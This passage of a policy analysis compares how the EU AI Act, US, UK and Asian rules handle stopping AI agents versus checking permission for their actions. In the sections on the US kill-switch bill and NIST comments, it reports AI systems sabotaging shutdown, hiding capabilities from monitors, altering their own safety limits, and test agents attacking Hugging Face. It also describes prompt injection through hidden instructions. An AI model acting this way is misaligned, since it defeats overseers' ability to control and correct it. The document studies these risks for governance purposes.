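The main example is the conformity assessment, which Osborne Clarke defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must complete it before the system goes on the market or into service, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. According to the European Parliament and Council, some manufacturers may do the assessment without an outside body if they have applied official standards or specifications that cover all the requirements.

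Assessors might confirm that the hiring agent keeps logs and that a person can halt it, but they can't confirm that anybody permitted it to reject a particular applicant, because they finished before she applied. The trading rules also start with approval of a whole algorithm, but they then require software to check every order. The AI Act has no equally general rule for the outputs of high-risk systems.

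### Safeguards before and after

The table places the main safeguards. The company with the hiring agent is a deployer.

| Article | Who acts | What the Act requires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify risks and reduce them to an acceptable level | Before sale and throughout the system's life |
| 26(1) | Deployer | Use the system according to its instructions | Throughout use |
| 14(5) | Deployer | Have two people confirm certain biometric matches before acting on them | Before an action |
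| 14(4)(d) | Person overseeing the system | Be able to disregard, override or reverse an output | Before or after it takes effect |
| 14(4)(e) | Person overseeing the system | Be able to intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | During operation, usually after noticing a problem |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use | After finding a risk |
| 20 | Provider | Take corrective action | After finding a fault |
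| 72 and 73 | Provider | Monitor systems in use and report serious incidents | After sale |
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logs | Throughout use |

Article 9 doesn't mention permission checks, but a provider might add one to comply with it. Teichmann explains that Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risk that remains after other measures to an acceptable level. The hiring agent's provider might do this by requiring a recruiter to approve every rejection. It might also hold the emails for a day so that a recruiter can check them for suspicious patterns before they go out. The Act doesn't specify which measure to use, but the provider has to justify its choice.

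Article 14(4)(d) applies both before and after an AI system's output takes effect. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the person overseeing a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. For example, a recruiter overseeing an AI agent can disregard a rejection only before the applicant receives it, but can reverse it afterward by inviting the applicant to an interview. If the company has set up the agent only to recommend rejections, applicants hear nothing until the recruiter acts, but if the agent sends the emails itself, each decision stands unless the recruiter objects.

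The suspension duty in Article 26(5) is good evidence that a deployer may have to stop a system even when it had permission to use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it *in accordance with the instructions* may create a risk of the kind the Act covers. Suppose the recruiters follow all the provider's instructions and then notice that the agent rejects nearly everyone with a foreign degree. The company may still have to suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities.

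If the rejections breached EU discrimination law, they could also count as a "serious incident". The definition covers breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. In that case, the company would have to tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Article 20 also requires the provider to take corrective action after sale. This may affect many more organizations than one deployer stopping its own use of the system. For instance, a recall can mean disabling a system that customers already use. A provider that developed both the hiring agent and the AI model inside it would generally report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

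The logs that Article 12 requires are useful for both mechanisms because they can show that a recruiter approved a rejection and help an analyst find a pattern of bad rejections. But a system can comply with a duty to record approvals and still send a rejection email that no one approved. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

### Live facial recognition by the police

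Article 5(3) combines rules on prior authorization, later approval and stopping use. It concerns "real-time" remote biometric identification, in which software compares people with a database almost as soon as a camera captures them. The Act bans the police from using it in public places, except to search for missing people, prevent certain serious threats or locate suspects in serious crimes.

Suppose a girl disappears near a railway station, and the police want the station's cameras to look for her. Osborne Clarke's text sets out the ordinary procedure:

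1. The country must already have a law that allows this use. Each member state can decide whether to have one.
2. The police assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
3. They send a reasoned request to a court, or to an independent authority whose decisions are binding.
4. The court may authorize the search only if the evidence satisfies it that the search is necessary and proportionate. It must also keep the search to the time, the area and the people that are strictly necessary.
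5. The police switch on the system and notify two regulators of its use.

In a justified emergency, the police may start using the system before they have the court's authorization. They must request authorization without undue delay, and at the latest within 24 hours of switching on the system. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs.

By that time the system has run for 30 hours. The 24-hour limit applies to the request. The paragraph sets no deadline for the court's answer, although national law may set one. In an emergency, the police may also postpone registering the system, but the Act makes no similar exception for the assessment of fundamental rights.

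Whether the police had permission on Monday is open to argument. The Act let them start, provided the emergency was genuine and they asked the court in time. If that counts as permission, the court's refusal resembles a revocation. But a revocation normally leaves earlier actions alone, and the police must delete Monday's results too. This fits better with the view that their permission was provisional and depended on the court's later agreement. The paragraph sets out what the police must do after a refusal but doesn't settle which view is right. The answer might matter if a traveler whom the system misidentified on Monday later sues.

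The court's approval of the search on Tuesday would differ from ratification in agency law, because the police don't act on the court's behalf and the Act had already allowed them to start. The police can seek approval after starting only in an emergency. If they had time to ask before starting on Monday and chose not to, the paragraph provides no way for the court to authorize the search retroactively.

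The court has to decide whether the search is necessary and proportionate. Finding the girl doesn't by itself meet that test, just as the counterfeit coupons in *Di Re* didn't justify the search that uncovered them. A court that decides before the search can't be influenced by its result, but one that decides a day later may already know what the cameras found, and Article 5(3) doesn't expressly forbid the court from considering it.

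The reason for a stop determines what an investigator can infer from it. If the police stop because the court has refused, they lacked authorization to continue. If they find the girl at 11 a.m. on Monday and switch the system off, the stop shows only that they no longer needed it, and the Act's wording still appears to require them to request authorization by Tuesday morning. If an operator halts the system because it keeps matching the wrong children, a court authorization might still be in force.

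Stopping and deleting are also limited remedies. If officers had already questioned the misidentified traveler, deleting the match would not undo the questioning. The Act reduces this risk by forbidding decisions based solely on the system's output if they have adverse legal effects.

Even this strict rule doesn't require permission for every operation. The court gives a narrow standing permission for one use, within limits of time, place and person. The system might then compare 50,000 faces with the girl's photograph without anyone asking the court about each comparison.

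### Searching recorded footage

Article 26(10) applies a weaker form of the same mechanisms to biometric identification after the event, for example when the police search last week's recordings for a suspect.

| | Live identification, Article 5(3) | Later identification, Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting without authorization | Only in a justified emergency | Allowed, with no emergency condition |
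| Latest time for the request | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Who decides | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court or an administrative authority, subject to judicial review |
| If the answer is no | Stop at once and delete all data, results and outputs | Stop at once and delete the linked personal data |
| Exemption | None from the need for authorization | First identification of a possible suspect, based on verifiable facts linked to the offence |

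The main difference, shown in the first row, is that live identification requires prior authorization except in an emergency, while for recordings the police may apparently choose to ask either before the search or within 48 hours. The paragraph on recordings doesn't state when the 48 hours begin, though the natural reading is that they begin when the search starts.

A search of recordings can finish in minutes. If the police search footage on Monday and request authorization on Wednesday, the search may be over before they get an answer. Deleting the data is then the only part of the remedy that has any effect. A live search of a station may go on for days, so an order to stop it can still prevent most of the intrusion.

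### Does a stop button satisfy the Act?

The website Agent Gate's *EU AI Act • Article 14 Deep Dive*, from a vendor, calls the ability to halt an agent the most fundamental requirement of Article 14 and says that all other oversight is meaningless without it. The text of the article gives the stop button no such rank. It comes last in a list of five abilities that the overseer must have "as appropriate and proportionate":

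- to understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies
- to stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too readily
- to interpret its output correctly
- to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a stop button or a similar procedure.

A system whose only safeguard is a stop button would normally fall short of the Act. If the recruiter can't see whom the agent has rejected or why, she has little reason to press the button, even if it works perfectly. Article 14 also leaves the duties on risk management, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity in place. According to Article 14(2), human oversight matters particularly for risks that persist despite those other requirements. Its role is therefore somewhat like the backup role of emergency stops under the Machinery Regulation.

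The Act doesn't always require a literal stop button. Another procedure that brings the system to a safe halt is enough, and because the list of oversight measures applies only as appropriate and proportionate, some systems may hardly need one. If software ranks applicants for a recruiter who reads every file, it takes no action that she would have to interrupt, and her ability to disregard the ranking protects applicants far more than a stop button would. Being able to halt the system matters more for an agent that sends 250 rejections in a minute, because each further minute of operation affects more people.

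Perez complains that the provision leaves the hardest questions open, including who may stop the system, how to handle a system that resists, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Article 26 partly answers the first by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer still chooses among its qualified staff, and the article sets no standard for how much evidence they need before stopping the agent.

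### Does the Act require permission for each action?

Article 14(5) comes closest to requiring pre-execution authorization. It covers remote biometric identification systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As under default deny, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system, which matches a visitor to a photograph on a list of banned fans. Two stewards compare the faces and correctly confirm the match. If his ban ended last week, the stadium still has no grounds to turn him away. Article 14(5) requires the stewards to verify the match, which is one condition for turning him away, but not to check whether the stadium is permitted to do so.

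The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

The ban on intimate images depends more directly on permission, because the person shown must have consented to that particular image. The European Parliament and Council add in a recital that the safeguards for systems intended to make such images should include a way to collect and demonstrate consent. This looks much like a permission check for each image, but a recital is an introductory passage that helps to interpret a law and doesn't create duties of its own.

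Outside these special cases, readers disagree about whether the article on human oversight applies to each action an agent takes. The Futurium post *Article 14 at runtime* takes the broad view that it already does. The article's wording gives this view some support, since the overseer must be able to override an output "in any particular situation" and the oversight measures must match the system's level of autonomy. If the hiring agent sends its emails within milliseconds, the recruiter cannot override a rejection before it arrives, so one could argue that the provider must make the agent wait for her.

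On the narrower reading, which fits the text better, the Act requires an overseer who *can* step in, but doesn't require that person to decide on every action. Article 14(5) contains an explicit rule against acting before two people have given confirmation, introduced with the words "in addition". If the general rule already required someone to approve every output, this rule would add only a second person. Article 14(4)(d) also lists reversing an output among the overseer's options, which implies that some outputs will take effect before the overseer intervenes.

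The broad reading is still persuasive for some actions. If an agent's mistakes would be serious, irreversible and too fast for a person to stop, it is hard to see how anyone could "effectively" oversee it, as Article 14(1) requires, unless something holds the action back. But a short delay or an automated rule might be enough, so even here the Act doesn't necessarily require human approval.

A duty to get permission can also arise indirectly, through the provider's instructions. Article 26(1) requires the company using the hiring agent to take appropriate measures to follow those instructions. If the provider writes in them that a recruiter must approve every rejection, that rule becomes part of the company's legal duty.

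### Translating the Act into permission checks

Das (2026), in *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws*, proposes enforcing parts of the Act with the gateway from Das's earlier drafts. Like them, this draft has no official standing. It suggests how several articles could supply the conditions that the gateway verifies before it releases an action:

- Article 9: if the risk assessment requires human approval for transfers above EUR 10,000, the gateway refuses such a transfer without it.
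- Article 13, on information for deployers: if the instructions limit an agent to customer support in the EU, the gateway blocks it from doing other work.
- Article 14: a recruiter's approval to reject one applicant can't release the rejection of another.
- Article 14(5): the gateway looks for two confirmations of the same match and refuses a second one from the same person.
- Article 50: a publishing system holds back AI-generated content until it carries a required label.

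Das also notes that a log at the gateway could distinguish actions an agent only proposed from those that took effect. This would help an auditor find out how many of the hiring agent's rejections reached applicants.

Das doesn't claim that the design makes a company compliant. Lawyers or managers must first decide what the Act requires and turn the answer into a rule that software can apply. Das also accepts that some uses don't require human approval of every action, and considers the design disproportionate for low-risk applications.

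Some of the Act's articles are harder to turn into rules than others. A computer can easily count two confirmations, but it can't establish that a police search is necessary and proportionate. It can check that a court has authorized the search and that the time and place match, though even this simpler check has to allow for emergencies. A gateway that always required the court's authorization first would block an urgent search that Article 5(3) permits. To enforce that article, the Act's best example of prior authorization, the gateway would need a second route that records the claimed emergency, sets a 24-hour deadline for requesting authorization and shuts the system off if the court refuses.

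Das intends the design mainly for high-stakes settings such as defence, critical infrastructure and satellites. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so in defence it would often supply no rules for the gateway to enforce. Das reports no measured delays for the design and recommends that anyone who builds it measure the delay at each stage separately.

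### When the duties apply

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amendments, in force since July 27, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 9, 12, 14, 20 and 26. According to the European Parliament and Council, the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, and its text sets two new dates:

- December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III. These include the hiring agent and biometric identification.
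- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, as listed in Annex I.

Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives the same dates for the deployers' duties. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the postponement doesn't mention. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the EU has also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so they have little to apply to before those dates.

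The high-risk duties cover systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case. If the company starts using its hiring agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it may never have to meet these requirements. Replacing the underlying AI model might count as a significant change, but the amended text is unclear on this.

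The ban on live facial recognition and the authorization procedure in Article 5(3) have applied since February 2, 2025. The weaker rule for recorded footage won't apply until December 2027. The ban on intimate images applies from December 2, 2026.

A year after the first bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them. It says authorities could enforce the bans from August 2, 2025, whereas a European Commission review report says the enforcement rules apply only from August 2, 2026. Member states were still appointing the responsible authorities when the Commission wrote that report.

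Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission published guidelines on the original bans in February 2025. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes their particular focus on the safeguards for live biometric identification, including prior authorization. For high-risk systems, the amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, including those on human oversight and deployers' duties. The amendments set no deadline for these guidelines, but they require guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a template, by September 2, 2027.

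Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. It is based on the 2024 text, which the amendments left unchanged on this point. The guideline may also help companies in other countries, but it can't settle what the article means across the EU.

Harmonised standards would matter more in practice, because a provider that follows them can generally presume that its system meets the requirements they cover. They could specify, for example, what a safe state is or how quickly a stop must work. The European Parliament and Council cited delays to these standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Until the standards are ready, the hiring agent's provider has to decide for itself whether a stop button, a one-day delay or a recruiter's approval is enough, and defend that choice in its conformity assessment.

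## Rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and Asia

Outside the EU, rules written for AI mostly concern stopping it, while permission for individual actions is covered mainly in security guidance. The table sorts the main texts by what they require or recommend. Perez, whose survey covers most of them, searched only for stopping provisions, so some of these laws may also contain approval rules that the survey does not list.

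| Instrument | What it asks for | Legal force and status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Stop | Binding; the shutdown article dates from 2020 |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | Stop, to end a violation | Binding since January 2026 |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Stop | Binding since March 2026 |
| China's measures on generative AI and on human-like AI services | Stop | Binding since 2023 and July 2026 |
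| California's AI Transparency Act | Stop, after losing a licence | Binding; operative since August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | Stop | Bill, in a House subcommittee in early October |
| Last-resort shutdown clause, United Kingdom | Stop | Amendment proposed in the House of Lords by late August |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Stop | Voluntary |
| NIST's ten tenets on agents' identity and permissions | Permission | Guidance, published in October |
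| EU AI Act | Both, though permission only in special cases | Binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| "Red lines" clause, United Kingdom | Approval of a product, which must not be able to evade shutdown | Amendment proposed in the House of Lords by late August |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Neither; they require incident reports | Binding; New York's from January 2027 |
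| Executive Order 14,409, United States | Neither | In force; sets up a voluntary scheme |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Neither; it recommends controls and audits | Voluntary |

The executive order creates a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to advanced models, and states that nothing in the section creating it authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance". This limits the government's power to approve models but doesn't affect a company's own rule that its finance manager must approve large payments.

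### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments, including national, regional and international texts written mainly to govern AI, along with related technical standards and company policies. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban particular outputs, such as deepfakes. Perez counts a provision as a binding stopping requirement if it lets someone order an interruption or requires someone to carry one out or make one possible. Only seven of the forty instruments contain such a provision: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's law, and two instruments each from China and Korea.

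Perez's way of counting understates how common stopping requirements are in law. Thirteen of the forty entries are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem and have no stopping requirement. If they counted as one entry, the result would be seven out of 28. About ten more entries are pledges, standards or company policies, which aren't law. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities, so it doesn't count the EU's trading rules, which require firms to be able to cancel their algorithms' orders immediately.

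Several of the seven do little to stop a running system, and only the EU AI Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law are aimed at one. California's law covers a company that licenses its AI system to another firm, which then alters it so that its output can no longer carry information about its origin. The company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the firm must stop using the system, but everyone else can keep using it. This stop is based on permission, because the firm's duty to stop depends on losing its licence and not on whether its use is causing harm.

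Perez finds three main gaps in the seven:

- Coordination: none provides for stopping an agent in several places at once or sets an order for doing so.
- Preservation: almost none specifies what to keep when a system stops. China's 2026 measures are a partial exception, because they require a provider that limits or stops a service over a major security threat to store the relevant records.
- Restarting: none names who may return a system to service, or on what evidence.

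The second gap also affects permission. If a company shuts down its payment agent and loses the record of approvals, there may be no way to find out later which payments the finance manager had allowed.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House of Representatives. It would cover companies that offer other people an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The packaging company would be far too small, but the bill might cover the company whose model its payment agent uses.

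A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary could order it to take proportionate action after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
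- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

The bill's examples of lost control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without authorization or gains unauthorized access to its own model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A shutdown order on either ground would require a finding that the system lacked permission. An order after a $100 million loss would not require that finding, because an agent can cause such a loss through thousands of payments that its rules allowed. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report on the determination behind each order, so Congress could tell whether the order depended on a lack of permission.

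The press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June. The bill might not have applied to either. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The exclusion for red-teaming arguably ended when the agents left the controlled environment, since the bill's definition of red-teaming requires one, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The published text is also date-stamped July 13, a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, so the drafters probably didn't have that case in mind.

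In June, the government acted because someone had demonstrated a way around a model's safeguards. According to Perez, Anthropic argued that nobody had shown any resulting harm. Such a bypass isn't one of the four incidents, so the Secretary probably couldn't have used the bill to order the withdrawal.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (data on how it has been running), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would verify this through an audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

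The bill fills part of the preservation gap, but Perez notes that it sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming operation. It also doesn't apply to the companies that supply the computing power. The bill was in a House subcommittee in early October. California's legislature passed an earlier shutdown requirement, S.B. 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

### Last-resort powers in Britain

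The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. Members of Parliament have tried to add a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the first version, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), with eleven co-sponsors from several parties. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked on this version with Sobel.

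The House of Commons debated the bill on June 16, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a similar clause in the House of Lords, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated August 21. The clause would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems with many British users or with customers that run essential services. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network was compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk.

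The American bill would require an incident to have already happened, and one of its grounds would require at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The British minister could act on a risk, as long as a network was already compromised. Unlike some of the American grounds, the British test doesn't depend on whether anyone authorized what the AI system did.

The British clause goes further than the laws in Perez's survey in two respects. It covers data centres, so it could apply to the servers on which an agent runs even if the agent's operator refused to cooperate. It would also require a company to report the incident and take measures to prevent another before resuming operation. Companies would have to hold regular emergency exercises, which might reveal a broken shutdown mechanism before it was needed. Failure to comply could lead to up to two years in prison.

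Shutting down a data centre could also interrupt service to customers unconnected to the emergency, such as a hospital that keeps its records there. Under Sobel's version, the High Court could vary or cancel some of the minister's requirements and award compensation. Closing a British data centre wouldn't stop an agent whose model runs in another country. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* adds that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

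Kidron also proposed a "red lines" clause, under which some AI products would need approval from the AI Security Institute before anyone could offer them in the UK. Their makers would have to show that the products can't do certain things, including evading human oversight or shutdown. Like the EU's conformity assessment, this would authorize a product in advance rather than any particular payment.

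### Emergency shutdown in Korea and its neighbours

Since 2020, Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which Perez reproduces, has let the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown when one is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The developer or provider must comply unless it has good cause not to. Officials can therefore make the request before anyone is injured, but only to prevent physical harm, so the power wouldn't cover a payment agent that was emptying a company's account.

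The same article is much weaker on building the shutdown mechanism. The science minister may publish minimum safety measures that include one, but may only recommend that companies adopt them. A company that never built one could receive a shutdown request it couldn't carry out, and might cite this as good cause for not complying. The article also doesn't settle which agency should act, so in an emergency each might wait for another.

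Korea's newer Framework Act on AI doesn't fill these gaps. It requires providers of high-impact AI to assign people to manage and oversee it, and lets the minister, after an investigation, order a company to end a violation. Because an investigation takes time, this power is better suited to dealing with a company that has neglected its duties than to stopping an agent that is doing damage now. The act does provide for research into how to carry out the emergency shutdown in the older law.

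Vietnam's law assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. The Chinese measures mainly control information. For example, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, but this doesn't necessarily stop an agent from making payments.

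The report that accompanied the Singapore Consensus includes the principle that people should be able to interrupt an agent. Singapore had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so companies there may choose whether to follow that principle.

### Where American guidance puts permission

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Its item MANAGE 2.4, as Perez summarizes it, asks for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also asks organizations to assign responsibility for using these mechanisms. This describes post-detection intervention, since somebody has to notice the bad outcome first. The duplicate packaging invoices would qualify, even though the agent had permission for every payment, because the company meant it to pay for actual deliveries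 and it was paying for deliveries that never happened.

NIST covers authorization mostly in its security publications, such as its guidelines on digital identity (SP 800-63) and its catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53). It asked the public whether this guidance needs additions for AI agents, and received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) summarizes the comments for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

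The most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft among others, is that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. The commenters also regard hidden instructions in the material an agent reads as the greatest threat, and doubt that a model can reliably resist them. Two research organizations cite attacks that adapt to a model's defences and succeed more than 90 percent of the time. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore ask for at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model. Such a layer is essentially the kind of permission check Bhattarai and Vu describe.

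A second large group, which includes the identity company Okta, wants each agent to have its own verifiable identity, narrow permissions and credentials that software can revoke at machine speed. Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, is among those that want human oversight to increase with the stakes. Its example is an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.

Several of these companies want both mechanisms, so those that sell detection products evidently don't regard detection as a substitute for permission. Elastic proposes monitoring that learns an agent's normal behaviour, isolates the agent if it acts suspiciously, and reverses its actions. CrowdStrike sells a kill switch for agents but also asks for an enforcement layer.

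### When the two rulebooks don't meet

A company could follow MANAGE 2.4 without ever checking whether an agent has permission to make a payment, or follow the guidance on identity and access without a plan for stopping an agent that misuses its access. In many companies, different departments read the two sets of documents, so an AI risk team may be responsible for stopping agents while a security team manages their credentials.

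According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both argued to NIST that the definitions of an incident in federal security law and in NIST's own response guide don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. Suppose the security team looks at the duplicate invoices and finds valid credentials, a familiar account and sums within the limit. It may conclude there was no security incident and never alert the risk team, which could have paused the agent.

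A stop order may also leave permissions in place. If Homeland Security ordered a provider to stop running its model and the model came back two weeks later, the packaging company's agent might resume under permissions that nobody had reviewed.

The evidence is also held in different places. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the provider to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, but it would not require the packaging company to keep the finance manager's approvals in its files. Investigators would need both sets of records to establish what the agent did and whether it had permission.

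State laws don't connect incident reporting to intervention either. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's RAISE Act requires them to send similar reports to an office in its Department of Financial Services. As Perez points out, neither law specifies what the recipient should do with a report.

Keeping the rules separate helps in an emergency, because an official can usually order a shutdown without first working out who approved what. It causes problems afterwards, when somebody has to revoke old permissions, find the records and decide whether the agent may start again.

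### The case against a separate legal category

Advocates of permission systems want institutions to treat execution-time authorization as a separate category. A law could do this by defining permission checks and requiring them for certain agents, though there are good reasons to hesitate.

The first is the cost of compliance, which Wallsten and Lam observe weighs more heavily on small firms. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest technology companies' resources in mind could shut out small developers. A company with one agent that pays 40 invoices a month may not need signed, expiring authorities tied to the exact details of every payment, since its finance manager could make the payments herself.

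A law might also require one design before anyone knows which works best. A law that accepted only deterministic checks would exclude Google's AI judge, which can block actions that no fixed rule covers. But an ordinary anomaly detector would qualify, without checking permission, if the law accepted any component that can block an action.

Some designs would be hard to place in either category. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that didn't become law, would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying if a user twice showed credible signs of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation and decided what to do. Detection triggers the stop, but requiring a human decision before the chatbot can reply again works much like default deny.

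Vendors also have a stake in the definition. Wallsten and Lam report that several commenters are promoting their own approach to agent identity as the foundation for NIST's guidance. If NIST adopted one, every competitor would have to build to it. Das and GOLDAi's founder have also both applied for patents related to their designs, so a law that closely described either design might force other companies to pay for a licence.

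Wallsten and Lam don't think any one group of vendors currently controls the process, because the comments come from many kinds of company and no single kind is concentrated enough to dictate the result. They worry more that once a standard exists, even a voluntary one, courts may use it to judge whether a company was careful enough, government buyers may require it, and insurers may base their terms on it. Making the guidance voluntary therefore doesn't fully answer the objections about cost and design.

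These arguments are stronger against creating a separate category than against requiring permission. Lawmakers can require permission for particular actions without defining a general mechanism. The American rule for brokers is similar in that it requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject certain orders but leaves the design to the broker. A comparable rule for AI agents might bar companies from letting an agent transfer more than a set sum without a recorded approval of the amount and recipient. A small firm could comply with a signed form, while a bank could build a gateway.

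Someone would still have to choose the actions and sums such a rule covers. The rule would also do nothing about harm from actions the company has permitted, so the company would need a way to stop its agent as well.
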